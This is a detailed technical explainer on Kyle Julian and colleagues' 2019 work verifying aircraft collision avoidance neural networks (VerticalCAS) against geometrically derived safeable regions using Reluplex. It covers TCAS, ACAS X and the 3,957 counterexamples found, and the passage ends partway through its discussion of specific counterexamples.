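# Kyle Julian on linear approximations of safe regions for aircraft collision avoidance networks

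## Collision avoidance networks and how they were tested before 2019

An aircraft collision avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and instructs the pilot to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close. It is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control, and it acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues examined whether a neural network could choose these instructions without ever giving unsafe advice. They worked out the regions where each instruction is provably safe, then used a program to search their networks for instructions given outside those regions, and found thousands of cases.

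Kyle Julian did this work as a doctoral student in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford, and finished a thesis there in 2020. Julian was first author of the 2016 proposal to use neural networks in collision avoidance systems and a co-author of the 2017 study that was the first to prove properties of such networks. Julian and Shivam Sharma of the University of Michigan are listed as equal contributors to the 2019 paper, which they wrote with Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and Mykel Kochenderfer.

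### From rules to a table of scores

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system, and the intruder is the aircraft it has to avoid. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) happens when the two are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same time. This means the intruder is inside a flat cylinder around the ownship, 500 ft in radius and reaching 100 ft above and below, which the 2019 paper calls the puck. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 survey of the field by Katz, Moss and colleagues, cites an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten ends in a collision. Counting NMACs is still convenient because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

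Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which became mandatory after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS uses rules that experts wrote by hand. It projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity, and if the aircraft would soon come too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical room. It then selects the mildest instruction, or advisory, in that direction that still leaves the required gap. The projections assume the pilot takes five seconds to react. Katz and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews complied.

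As traffic grew denser, TCAS produced more nuisance alerts. Its many rules interact, so engineers who changed one to suppress these alerts could not easily predict the effect on collision risk. This is largely why the US Federal Aviation Administration began to support a successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), around 2010.

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions that follow one another under uncertainty. The model has states (where the aircraft are and how they are moving), actions (the advisories), probabilities of passing from one state to another under each action, and rewards. The rewards here are mostly penalties: a very large one for a collision, and small ones for alerting the pilot at all, for strengthening an advisory and for reversing it. A computer then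 works backwards from the moment of possible collision and fills in a score Q for every state s and action a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, T is the probability of reaching the next state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Each score therefore accounts for the best that the system can do afterwards. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores for the states that are plausible given noisy sensors, averages them for each advisory, and issues the advisory with the highest average.

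Regulators have accepted both TCAS and ACAS X, and neither uses a neural network. According to an October 2025 survey by Katz and colleagues, TCAS uses rules and ACAS X uses a table of scores. The survey describes compressing that table into a neural network as recent research. Katz and colleagues also expect that certifying systems with learned components will require new regulatory processes. The networks discussed below are all prototypes or research models.

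### Compressing the table

The table grows with every state variable. The problem was worst in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, whose horizontal logic issues turns and needs seven variables to describe an encounter. Its table had 120 million grid states with five advisories each, or 600 million scores. Even after engineers had thinned the original table by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 GB. A modern computer can easily store that much, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore wanted a version that would fit on the hardware already in service. They thought less than 120 MB would be small enough.

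In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues proposed training a neural network to reproduce the scores and storing it instead of the table. Their network had about 600,000 parameters and needed 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

A collision avoidance network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes every sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives one score per advisory. Because a ReLU is made of two straight pieces, the network's output is piecewise linear, made up of a very large number of flat facets. The proofs of 2017 and 2019 both depend on this property.

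Approximating the scores well is not enough, because what matters in the cockpit is which score comes first. In many states the best and the second-best advisory score almost the same, so a tiny error can swap them. Ordinary training minimises the squared error and pays no attention to such swaps. Training only on the identity of the best advisory would avoid them but lose the scores, which the system needs for averaging over uncertain states and for encounters with several intruders. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, a training penalty that depends on the direction of the error. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write out a later version of it. Let e be the network's score minus the table's, N the number of advisories and c a constant:

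- the penalty is e² where the network scores the best advisory too high or another one too low, since neither error can overturn the choice;
- it is c(e² + |e|) where the network scores an inferior advisory too high;
- it is c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) where the network scores the best advisory too low.

The factor N − 1 balances the one best advisory against the N − 1 others. With nine advisories and c = 40, the value they used, the penalty for an error of one point is 1, 80 or 640 depending on its direction, so the network learns to make errors in the harmless direction.

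In the ACAS Xu work, the asymmetric loss preserved 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% for ordinary squared error. The network's choice still differed from the table's in about 2% of all grid states. The loss therefore strongly discourages bad choices of advisory but does not rule them out in any particular state.

### VerticalCAS

The ACAS X systems were partly still in development and not open to everyone, so for the 2019 check Julian and colleagues built a simplified, open-source substitute, VerticalCAS. It is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, and is not the system that those aircraft carry. It only issues vertical advisories. Five variables describe the encounter:

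- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, h, from −8,000 to 8,000 ft;
- the vertical speed of the ownship, from −100 to 100 ft/s;
- the vertical speed of the intruder, over the same range;
- the previous advisory;
- the time to loss of horizontal separation, τ, in seconds.

The last one, τ, reduces the horizontal geometry to the time left until the aircraft are 500 ft apart horizontally. If r is the horizontal distance between them and r_v is the speed at which it shrinks, then τ = (r − 500 ft) / r_v. Two aircraft 10,500 ft apart and closing at 500 ft/s have τ = 20 s. When τ reaches zero, the intruder is horizontally at the edge of the puck, and only a difference in altitude can prevent an NMAC.

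There are nine advisories. "Clear of conflict" (COC) requires no action from the pilot. Each of the others sets a range of vertical speeds and the minimum acceleration, as a fraction of gravity (g), with which the ownship must move towards that range.

| Advisory | Meaning | Vertical speed (ft/min) | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | any | g/4 |
| DNC | Do not climb | 0 or lower | g/4 |
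| DND | Do not descend | 0 or higher | g/4 |
| DES1500 | Descend | −1,500 or lower | g/4 |
| CL1500 | Climb | +1,500 or higher | g/4 |
| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent | −1,500 or lower | g/3 |
| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb | +1,500 or higher | g/3 |
| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent | −2,500 or lower | g/3 |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb | +2,500 or higher | g/3 |

An ownship in level flight that receives CL1500 needs about three seconds at g/4 to reach the target climb rate. The previous advisory limits which advisories the system may issue next. For example, the system may not issue a strengthened climb or descent directly after COC, because that would confuse the pilot.

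Julian and colleagues solved the decision process for VerticalCAS and trained nine networks on the result, one for each previous advisory. Each network takes the four remaining variables as inputs, has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, and returns nine scores. Each has a total of 270 ReLUs and about 11,000 parameters, and took about an hour to train.

When an NMAC is imminent and no manoeuvre can prevent it, the solved policy tends to advise COC ("clear of conflict"), because the collision penalty applies regardless and an alert would add a small penalty. To avoid showing pilots that advisory in this situation, VerticalCAS uses the advisory for τ = 6 s whenever τ is below 6 s. The networks follow the same rule, so their outputs at shorter times never reach the pilot.

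### Simulation and proofs about single decisions

Before 2019 the main evidence for such networks came from simulation. In the first test of the ACAS Xu network, which simulated 1.5 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, the probability of an NMAC was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the network's lower rate to its smoothness, since it interpolates between grid points while the table uses the value at the nearest one. But the network was fifty times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks. In a simulation of 10 million encounters, the first set of small networks did worse than an updated table, with an NMAC probability of 1.85 in 10,000 against 1.47. Two changes to the training lowered the networks' probability to 1.45. If every encounter counts equally, their advantage over the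 table is about 21 NMACs in 10 million encounters, which is too few to call the networks safer. The retrained networks also reversed their own advice slightly more often than the table did.

Simulation is good for comparing averages in this way, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a network never gives unsafe advice, because it tests finitely many encounters and a network returns scores for a continuum of inputs. Someone could in principle inspect every entry in a table that uses the nearest grid point, whereas a network's behaviour between simulated encounters is unknown. Rare failures are also hard to find. Katz and colleagues point out that estimating an NMAC probability of one in a billion by plain random sampling takes billions of encounters, and the more efficient sampling methods they describe reduce the computation needed without giving a guarantee.

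*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other kind of evidence. Julian and Kochenderfer were co-authors, and Guy Katz is a different person from Sydney Katz, first author of the 2025 survey. The Reluplex program takes a region of inputs with straight boundaries and a condition on the network's outputs, and decides whether any input in the region makes the network meet the condition. To prove a property, one uses the program to search for an input that violates it. The program either returns such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

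Verifying these networks is hard because of their ReLUs. Each ReLU has two modes, passing its input through or returning zero. Once all the modes are fixed, the network is linear, and the simplex method, an old algorithm, can determine whether a property holds. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. Reluplex starts without fixing them. It lets a candidate solution break some of the ReLU constraints, repairs these one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the same ReLU has needed repair several times (five in these experiments). Most ReLUs never needed a split. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the 2017 program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its checks on rounding error fall short of a strict guarantee.

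Reluplex was used to check ten properties on the 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which have 300 ReLUs each. Six properties held on every network tested. Reluplex proved a seventh for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. It found counterexamples to two more and timed out on the last. One property that held says that the network never rates "clear of conflict" (COC) as the best advisory when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours. One property that failed says that the network should advise either COC or "weak left", a gentle left turn, when the intruder has a large vertical separation and the previous advisory was "weak left". After eleven hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy,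 and the plan was to retrain the network.

A network can satisfy the first of these properties and the ownship can still hit the intruder. The formal definition has both aircraft flying at 960 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. The sharpest turn that ACAS Xu can order, 3 degrees per second, would move the ownship sideways by about 20 ft in that time, and the puck has a radius of 500 ft. The property also permits a turn in the wrong direction, because it excludes only COC.

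Julian and Kochenderfer later described properties of this sort as "only sanity checks that ought to hold", which do not guarantee safety over time. They are input-output properties, which each concern a single decision, whereas an encounter is a long series of decisions with both aircraft moving between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, found that most work on these networks still dealt with open-loop properties, which concern the network apart from the aircraft it steers.

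Jeannin and others had already analysed the ACAS X table by working out the input regions in which its advice cannot lead to a collision. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues thought it would be interesting to combine those regions with their own program. A property of a single decision would then give information about the rest of the encounter. But the regions have curved borders and Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so somebody would first have to approximate the borders with straight lines.

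## Geometric proof: where an advisory is safe

The regions with curved borders come from *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016). They defined an advisory's safe region as the set of intruder positions for which no NMAC occurs if the ownship follows that advisory throughout. The region depends on how aircraft move and how pilots comply, not on what produced the advisory, so the same regions can be used to check a table or a neural network.

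### The flight path and the puck

The proof finds the safe region of a climb by first considering a pilot who does only what the advisory requires. The ownship accelerates upwards at exactly the required rate a until it reaches the target vertical speed v_lo, then holds that speed. Jeannin and colleagues call this path the nominal trajectory. It is a parabola while the speed is changing and a straight line afterwards.

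Julian and colleagues write its height as a function of τ, the time to loss of horizontal separation. If v is the ownship's vertical speed when the advisory arrives, then by the time the intruder reaches the edge of the puck the ownship has gained

- h_n(τ) = ½aτ² + vτ, if τ is less than (v_lo − v)/a;
- h_n(τ) = v_lo·τ − (v_lo − v)²/(2a), if τ is longer.

The puck sweeps out a region as it moves along this path. An intruder that stays below that region is safe however the pilot complies, because climbing harder than the minimum puts the aircraft above the path. There is no safe region above the path, because CL1500 ("climb at 1,500 ft/min or more") sets no upper limit on the climb. The same argument applies to descents, with up and down reversed.

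If a level ownship receives CL1500 with a level intruder ahead, its target climb rate is 25 ft/s and its acceleration is g/4, about 8.04 ft/s². It reaches the target rate in 3.1 s, after climbing 39 ft. If τ was 10 s when the advisory came, the ownship has climbed 25 × 10 − 39 = 211 ft when the intruder arrives. The bottom of the puck is 100 ft below the ownship, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 111 ft above the ownship's starting altitude.

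If the intruder is climbing or descending, one first subtracts its vertical speed from both v and v_lo. The same side view also works for encounters that are not exactly head-on. An intruder whose path would pass 300 ft to the side of the ownship crosses a narrower part of the puck, which extends 400 ft to either side of its midpoint instead of 500 ft. An intruder that would pass more than 500 ft to the side cannot cause an NMAC.

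### When the closing speed is unknown

In this example only the front edge of the puck matters, because the puck keeps rising after the intruder reaches it. But if the ownship is still descending when it receives CL1500, it keeps sinking for a while, and the puck can come down on an intruder that was below it at the front edge. The proof must then account for the time the intruder takes to cross the puck, which is 1,000 ft divided by the horizontal closing speed, or one second at 1,000 ft/s and ten seconds at 100 ft/s.

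The ACAS X table includes closing speed as a variable, and Jeannin and colleagues used it in their formulas. The VerticalCAS networks receive only τ. Julian and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which the closing speed tends to zero and the aircraft never regain horizontal separation. The puck becomes infinitely long, and the intruder has to be below it at every moment from τ onwards.

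The worst-case assumption can greatly enlarge the unsafe region. Suppose the ownship is descending at 100 ft/s, the fastest rate in VerticalCAS, when it receives CL1500. At g/4 it needs 12.4 s to stop descending and loses 622 ft. A level intruder already at the edge of the puck and closing at 1,000 ft/s crosses it in one second, during which the ownship sinks 96 ft, so an intruder more than 196 ft below is safe. Under the worst-case assumption, it must be more than 722 ft below, which adds a band 526 ft deep to the unsafe region. The band shrinks as τ grows and disappears by 12.4 s, when the ownship is at its lowest point. For an ownship that starts level or climbing, the assumption adds nothing.

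This larger region is an over-approximation because it always contains the true unsafe region. If a network never gives the advisory in the larger region, it never gives it in the true one. But the check may now reject advice that would be safe at the actual closing speed. It also classifies some situations as hopeless even though a fast crossing would have saved the ownship, so a successful proof would cover fewer starting positions.

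### From safe to safeable

A safe region assumes that the ownship follows a single advisory for the rest of the encounter. The engineers developing ACAS X told Jeannin and colleagues that this was too strict. ACAS X is designed to disturb pilots as little as possible, so it often starts with COC ("clear of conflict") or a mild advisory such as "do not climb", and issues something stronger only if the encounter gets worse. Many of these opening advisories are not meant to be followed forever and would be unsafe if they were.

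Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as safeable if it is safe now or if a later advisory can still make it safe. Its safeable region takes three steps to construct:

1. Follow the advisory for one decision interval (one second in the 2019 check) along two extreme trajectories, the lowest and the highest that a complying pilot could fly.
2. From the lowest point of a climb, apply the strongest climb that the system can issue next. Any intruder that stays below the resulting path of the puck is avoidable.
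3. From the highest point, apply the strongest reversal, a descent. Any intruder that stays above that path is avoidable too.

The safeable region consists of all positions that pass either test and have no NMAC in the first interval. Positions outside it are unsafeable for that advisory.

In the earlier example, a level intruder 200 ft above the ownship at τ = 10 s is outside the safe region of CL1500, whose limit was 111 ft, but it is in the safeable region. If the pilot responds to CL1500 with an acceleration of g/2, which Jeannin and colleagues give as a typical upper limit, the ownship is 8 ft up and climbing at 16 ft/s after one second. If the system then reverses to SDES1500, a descent at 1,500 ft/min with an acceleration of g/3, the ownship is about 138 ft below its starting altitude when the intruder arrives, and the two pass 338 ft apart. With these figures, CL1500 is safeable against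 a level intruder at any altitude when τ exceeds about 7 s. The remaining unsafeable region is a wedge close to the ownship.

COC needs separate treatment because it requires no action from the pilot and so has no nominal trajectory. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) counts COC as safe if some other advisory would still be safe one second later, however the pilot accelerates in between, within a set limit.

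### Why safeable advice would be enough

Suppose that at least one advisory is safeable at the start of an encounter and the system issues one. No NMAC can happen during the next second. After that second, the ownship is somewhere between the two extreme trajectories, and by construction either the strongest strengthening or the strongest reversal is now permanently safe. A safeable advisory therefore exists again, the system issues one, and the same reasoning applies to the following second. A system that always issues a safeable advisory when one exists thus prevents every NMAC, except in encounters that begin where no advisory is safeable, such as two aircraft head-on at the same altitude one second apart.

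Each decision of a network can therefore be checked separately, as in the 2017 proofs. If all of them pass, the result holds for the whole encounter, but only under the assumptions of the geometry, some of which are strong.

The proof assumes that the intruder keeps a constant climb rate. A level intruder 50 ft above a level ownship, with τ = 10 s, is well inside the safe region of CL1500. But if the intruder begins the same climb at the same moment as the ownship, it stays 50 ft above and the result is an NMAC. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later removed this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that the ownship can always avoid the NMAC if it can accelerate harder than the intruder by a sufficient margin and its pilot uses that margin. The minimum acceleration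 they require is the advisory's own plus the intruder's maximum.

The proof also assumes that both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed. If the intruder in the first example speeds up and arrives after 6 s instead of 10, the ownship has gained only 111 ft rather than 211, so the safe limit drops from 111 ft to 11 ft. Using the worst-case closing speed does not account for this, because that speed is used to calculate how long the intruder takes to cross the puck after arriving. Cleaveland and colleagues allowed limited horizontal manoeuvres, but only for a single advisory that the ownship follows forever. They left safeable regions with a turning intruder to future work.

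The proof assumes a single intruder. With one intruder above and another below, there may be a safeable advisory for each but none that is safeable against both, because avoiding one may require a climb and avoiding the other a descent. Jeannin and colleagues did not model the special level-off advisory that ACAS X has for several intruders.

The safety argument assumes that every position and speed is known exactly. Real sensors have errors, so an intruder that appears to be 100 ft up in the example may be at 120 ft, on the unsafe side of the limit. The argument does not average over plausible states, as ACAS X does.

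Finally, the proof assumes that the pilot complies. This is not guaranteed. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. Even a pilot who complies needs time to react. Jeannin and colleagues modelled this delay, following earlier work that allows up to five seconds for a first advisory and three for a strengthened one. In their model, the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction during the delay, up to a set limit. In 2019 Julian and colleagues assumed an immediate response and left the delay to future work.

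If the pilot in the first example flies level for five seconds before starting to climb, the ownship has gained only 86 ft when the intruder arrives. The intruder is then safe only if it is at least 14 ft below the ownship's starting altitude. With an immediate climb, the limit was 111 ft above that altitude. Jeannin and colleagues proved the delayed version for single advisories, but their theorem about safeable regions assumes an immediate response, as does the 2019 check.

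### What KeYmaera X verified

Jeannin and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They modeled the encounter as a short program in which the system picks any advisory that meets the region's formula, the pilot picks any acceleration that complies, the aircraft fly on, and the cycle repeats any number of times. They proved that no run of this program contains an NMAC. The proof covers infinitely many pilot responses, and because the puck's size, the accelerations and the speeds appear in it as symbols, it holds for all permitted values. This is also why *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) could build on the regions in a later proof about neural networks.

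They wrote each region in two forms. The implicit form requires that the intruder be clear of the puck at every moment along the nominal trajectory. It is convenient for proofs, but checking every moment is slow. The explicit form gives the region's border directly, in pieces. For a descending ownship told to climb, the border follows the puck's rear lower corner on the way down, its flat bottom at the lowest point, and its front lower corner on the way up. A computer can evaluate the explicit form for billions of states. Jeannin and colleagues proved that the two forms agree.

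*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method that derives an explicit form automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reports that transferring the safety proof for single advisories from the implicit to the explicit form now takes 16 proof commands, down from over 200.

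The theorem on safeable regions rules out an NMAC as long as every advisory meets the formula, but Jeannin and colleagues had not formally proved that the system can always find another that does. Cleaveland and colleagues later added the existence of a follow-up to the definition, but they required only that some target vertical speed exist, even if ACAS X cannot issue it. The regions are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so an advisory that fails the formula may still be harmless. Julian and colleagues gave a written argument in 2019 for the change to τ and the worst-case closing speed, but no machine-checked proof.

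### Comparison with the ACAS X table

Jeannin and colleagues then compared their regions with run 13 of ACAS X, a development version for large airliners. Its table had about 648 billion combinations of states. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the formula while another advisory would have passed. They called states in which every advisory failed "unresolvable" and did not count them as counterexamples.

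With safe regions and a three-second delay, the 2015 paper reports 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all states. That percentage is probably too low. In the later, fuller paper, Jeannin and colleagues explain that they made the safe-region comparison only for the roughly 196 billion states whose previous advisory was COC. The 14.8 to 15.5 billion counterexamples reported in that paper are nearly 8% of those states.

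Most of these were the opening advisories that the engineers had called false alarms. With safeable regions, the count fell to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14% of all states, depending on the assumed delay and how freely the pilot might accelerate. Another 11 to 14 billion states were unresolvable. The table's states are not equally likely in flight, so none of these figures is a probability of an NMAC.

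Some counterexamples exposed real faults. In one, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min towards an intruder that is 600 ft higher, 4,000 ft away and descending at 1,500 ft/min. Without an advisory, the aircraft would exchange altitudes and pass with several hundred feet to spare. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The ownship levels off, the intruder descends to its altitude, and an NMAC occurs about 20 seconds later unless the system changes its advisory. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it. For a very similar case, Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began improving.

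In a safeable counterexample, no later advisory can correct the original one. In one example, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 ft above the ownship, descending faster and closing slowly from 1,500 ft away. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and another two pass before a new advisory takes effect, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent avoids the NMAC. An initial advisory to climb would have avoided it.

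The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores, but it was a test of ACAS X, not a proof. Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's grid points, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. They also left out the corrections ACAS X makes for nearby ground or to coordinate with another equipped aircraft.

### Turning manoeuvres

All these regions are for climbs and descents, whereas ACAS Xu advises turns. *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* (Adler and Jeannin, 2019) derives a safe region for an ownship that turns through less than 90 degrees along a circular arc and then flies straight. Adler and Jeannin proved the implicit form in KeYmaera X and were still proving that the explicit form agrees with it. The intruder in their model does not move. The region also requires a fixed angle at which the turn ends, but ACAS Xu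 advisories specify only a turn rate, such as 1.5 degrees per second. Adler and Jeannin planned to address this difference with a safeable region for turns.

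## The 2019 experiment: searching the networks for unsafe advisories

Julian and colleagues searched all nine VerticalCAS networks for states where the network issues an unsafeable advisory even though another advisory would be safeable. They checked every advisory that each network may issue.

### The region to search

The search leaves out states in which every advisory is unsafeable, because a network always gives some advisory and even a perfect network would fail the check there. Julian and colleagues found these states by computing the overlap of all the unsafeable regions. For CL1500 ("climb at 1,500 ft/min or more"), this leaves the states where CL1500 is unsafeable but another advisory, such as a stronger climb or a strong descent, would still work.

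Reluplex cannot search the remaining region directly because the region has curved borders and is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points may pass outside it. For example, removing the hopeless states from the middle can leave a gap between one piece above and another below. Linear constraints that must all hold at once always describe a convex region, so this region would need several separate searches even if its borders were straight.

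### Bands, straight lines and slices

Julian and colleagues made three adjustments. The first was for the ownship's climb rate, which can take any value from −100 to 100 ft/s. Each rate has a different unsafeable region, so they grouped the rates into 100 bands of 2 ft/s and drew one region per band, using the worst rate in the band for each border.

The CL1500 example shows roughly how much this enlarges the region. The calculation is not in the paper and uses the simpler border of the safe region. With τ = 10 s, the limit is 111 ft for a level ownship and 117 ft for one already climbing at 2 ft/s. A band from 0 to 2 ft/s has to use 111 ft throughout, so its border is up to 6 ft off.

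The second adjustment replaces curves with straight segments. A segment can be a chord, which joins two points on the curve, or a tangent, which touches it at one point. Julian and colleagues chose whichever kept the entire unsafeable region inside the new border. In the CL1500 example, the border curves upwards and the region lies above it. A chord would run above the curve and cut off part of the region, so this border needs tangents, which run below the curve. If the region were below the same curve, chords would be the right choice.

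The error from a straight segment is small. On a parabola with acceleration a, a segment lasting L seconds is off by at most aL²/8. At g/4, that is about 1 ft for a one-second segment, compared with 6 ft for the climb-rate band. The ownship in the example reaches its target climb rate after 3.1 s, and the error is zero from then on because the border is straight.

Finally, Julian and colleagues cut the region into slices. Each slice lies between two values of τ and has one straight lower and one straight upper border in altitude, so it is convex and Reluplex can search it in a single query. In each query, Reluplex searches the slice for an input that gives the advisory under test the highest of the nine scores. For slices below τ = 6 s, the network receives τ = 6 s as its input, as it would in use.

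### Why finding nothing is proof and a hit may not be

The bands, the straight segments and the worst-case closing speed all enlarge the unsafeable region, so a search that finds no violation still proves that none exists. But if Reluplex finds a violation, the input may lie in the few feet that the approximation added, where the advisory is actually safeable. Later methods that use the exact curved region can rule out these spurious counterexamples. Even a counterexample in the true region may not lead to an NMAC, because the region is based on the least helpful response that the advisory allows.

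The proof also depends on the boundary of the hopeless region, where no advisory is safeable. Julian and colleagues exclude this region from the search, so if it is too large, the search will skip states that do have a safeable advisory. Enlarging every advisory's unsafeable region before taking their overlap would enlarge the hopeless region too. The paper does not discuss this boundary separately. Any gap would be narrow, but an encounter could pass through it, and the step-by-step safety argument needs every state with a safeable advisory to be covered.

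The paper also does not state how Julian and colleagues set the intruder's climb rate, which is another input to the networks. The formulas for the regions and the 100 bands cover only the ownship's rate. If the intruder always flew level, the search did not cover climbing or descending intruders. If Reluplex could use any rate, some hits may combine a climbing intruder with a region drawn for a level one, and those hits would be weak evidence of unsafe advisories.

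Level flight seems more likely. The paper's example plots show a level intruder. In their December 2019 follow-up, Julian and Kochenderfer restricted the VerticalCAS analysis to level intruders and removed this input from the networks. The guide to the published code, SISL's *VerticalCAS* (2018), explains how to generate the table, train the networks and plot their advice, but it lists no verification step, so it does not settle the question.

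### 3,957 counterexamples

The search took 42,032 queries, with a decision interval of one second. There are 65 permitted combinations of network and advisory and 100 climb-rate bands, so each region had between six and seven slices on average. Reluplex ran for 11 hours on nine parallel threads, or about 8.5 seconds of computing time per query. Its successor, Marabou, mainly offers more efficient search heuristics, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022).

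Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 queries, or 9.4% of the total, although the paper prints 9.14%. The table below totals the paper's results by the advisory the network gave.

| Advisory given | Networks that may give it | Counterexamples | Networks with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 9 | 2,605 | 0 |
| DNC | 9 | 58 | 7 |
| DND | 9 | 33 | 5 |
| DES1500 | 9 | 222 | 5 |
| CL1500 | 9 | 118 | 6 |
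| SDES1500 | 6 | 325 | 0 |
| SCL1500 | 6 | 185 | 0 |
| SDES2500 | 4 | 212 | 0 |
| SCL2500 | 4 | 199 | 0 |

About two thirds of the counterexamples are COC ("clear of conflict") outputs, and every network has at least 209 of them. Reluplex found no counterexamples in 23 of the 65 combinations. For example, the network used after CL1500 never gave "do not climb" or "do not descend" in the regions searched. These 23 results are partial proofs, subject to the doubts about the hopeless region and the intruder's climb rate, and to Reluplex's rounding errors.

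The advisories come in mirror-image pairs, but Reluplex found 133 unsafeable descents at 1,500 ft/min after "do not descend" and only 47 unsafeable climbs at that rate after "do not climb". If the VerticalCAS table treats up and down alike, as the list of advisories suggests, much of this difference probably comes from the training of the individual networks. Julian and colleagues did not report the same check on the table, so it is unclear how many of the 3,957 counterexamples came from the table and how many from compressing it into networks.

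Julian and colleagues plotted where the counterexamples after COC occur, and found them most common around τ = 7 s. The plot covers only about one second, from 6 to 7 s. It stops at 6 s because the networks never receive a smaller value, so a counterexample plotted there may belong to any moment in the last six seconds. The plot has rough vertical stripes because Reluplex tends to return inputs on the edge of a slice. The peak therefore depends partly on where the slices begin and end, and is a rough guide to where a network needs retraining.

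The total of 3,957 depends on the slicing too. Reluplex returns at most one counterexample per query, so a slice counts once whether the network gives the wrong advisory throughout it or only in one corner. Cutting a slice that is wrong throughout into ten would add nine counterexamples. The situations the slices represent are also not equally likely in flight, so 9.4% is not the probability that a flight is unsafe. Nor can it be compared with the 0.14% or less of table states that Jeannin and colleagues found to fail the safeable test in ACAS X, because they counted grid points rather than slices.

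### Testing the straight lines

A second experiment tested whether replacing curves with straight lines had affected the results. Julian and colleagues checked all the permitted advisories of the network for previous advisory COC, using line segments of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 s. They tested each length twice, once with a search region slightly larger than the true one and once with a region slightly smaller, and kept the number of slices the same. The experiment used 143,048 queries on 25 threads.

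Each of the ten settings produced 1,476 counterexamples. If straight lines had produced spurious counterexamples, some should have disappeared when the region was smaller than the true one, but the count did not fall. Julian and colleagues think this is most likely because counterexamples usually occur where the border is already straight. The small size of the error also fits this result, since even a two-second segment at g/4 is off by only about 4 ft.

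In an undated copy of the paper on a University of Michigan website, Julian and colleagues instead report roughly 16,600 to 16,700 counterexamples, varying slightly with segment length. Shorter segments lowered the count when the region was too large and raised it when the region was too small, as one would expect. It is not clear which version came later. The number of queries, 143,048, does not resolve the conflict. It cannot be the total for ten equal settings because it is not divisible by ten, and an equal split would give only about 14,300 queries per setting, too few for 16,600 counterexamples. It may be the number of queries in each setting.

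Segment length hardly matters in either version, since the higher counts vary by less than about 1%. In both, the total depends strongly on slicing. The first experiment found 456 counterexamples for previous advisory COC, and the second found about three times or about 36 times as many, depending on the version. Neither version reports a similar test with narrower climb-rate bands, although the bands probably distort the region more than the straight lines do.

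### An imminent collision and an impossible boundary

Julian and colleagues discuss two counterexamples that call for different responses. In one, the network gives COC when the intruder is close in altitude and only seconds away. The unsafeable region for COC extends well into the area where the network gives it, so the problem is larger than a slightly misplaced boundary. Another advisory would still be safeable, but under COC the pilot receives no instruction. Julian and colleagues conclude that both the policy and the network should be changed to discourage COC in such situations.

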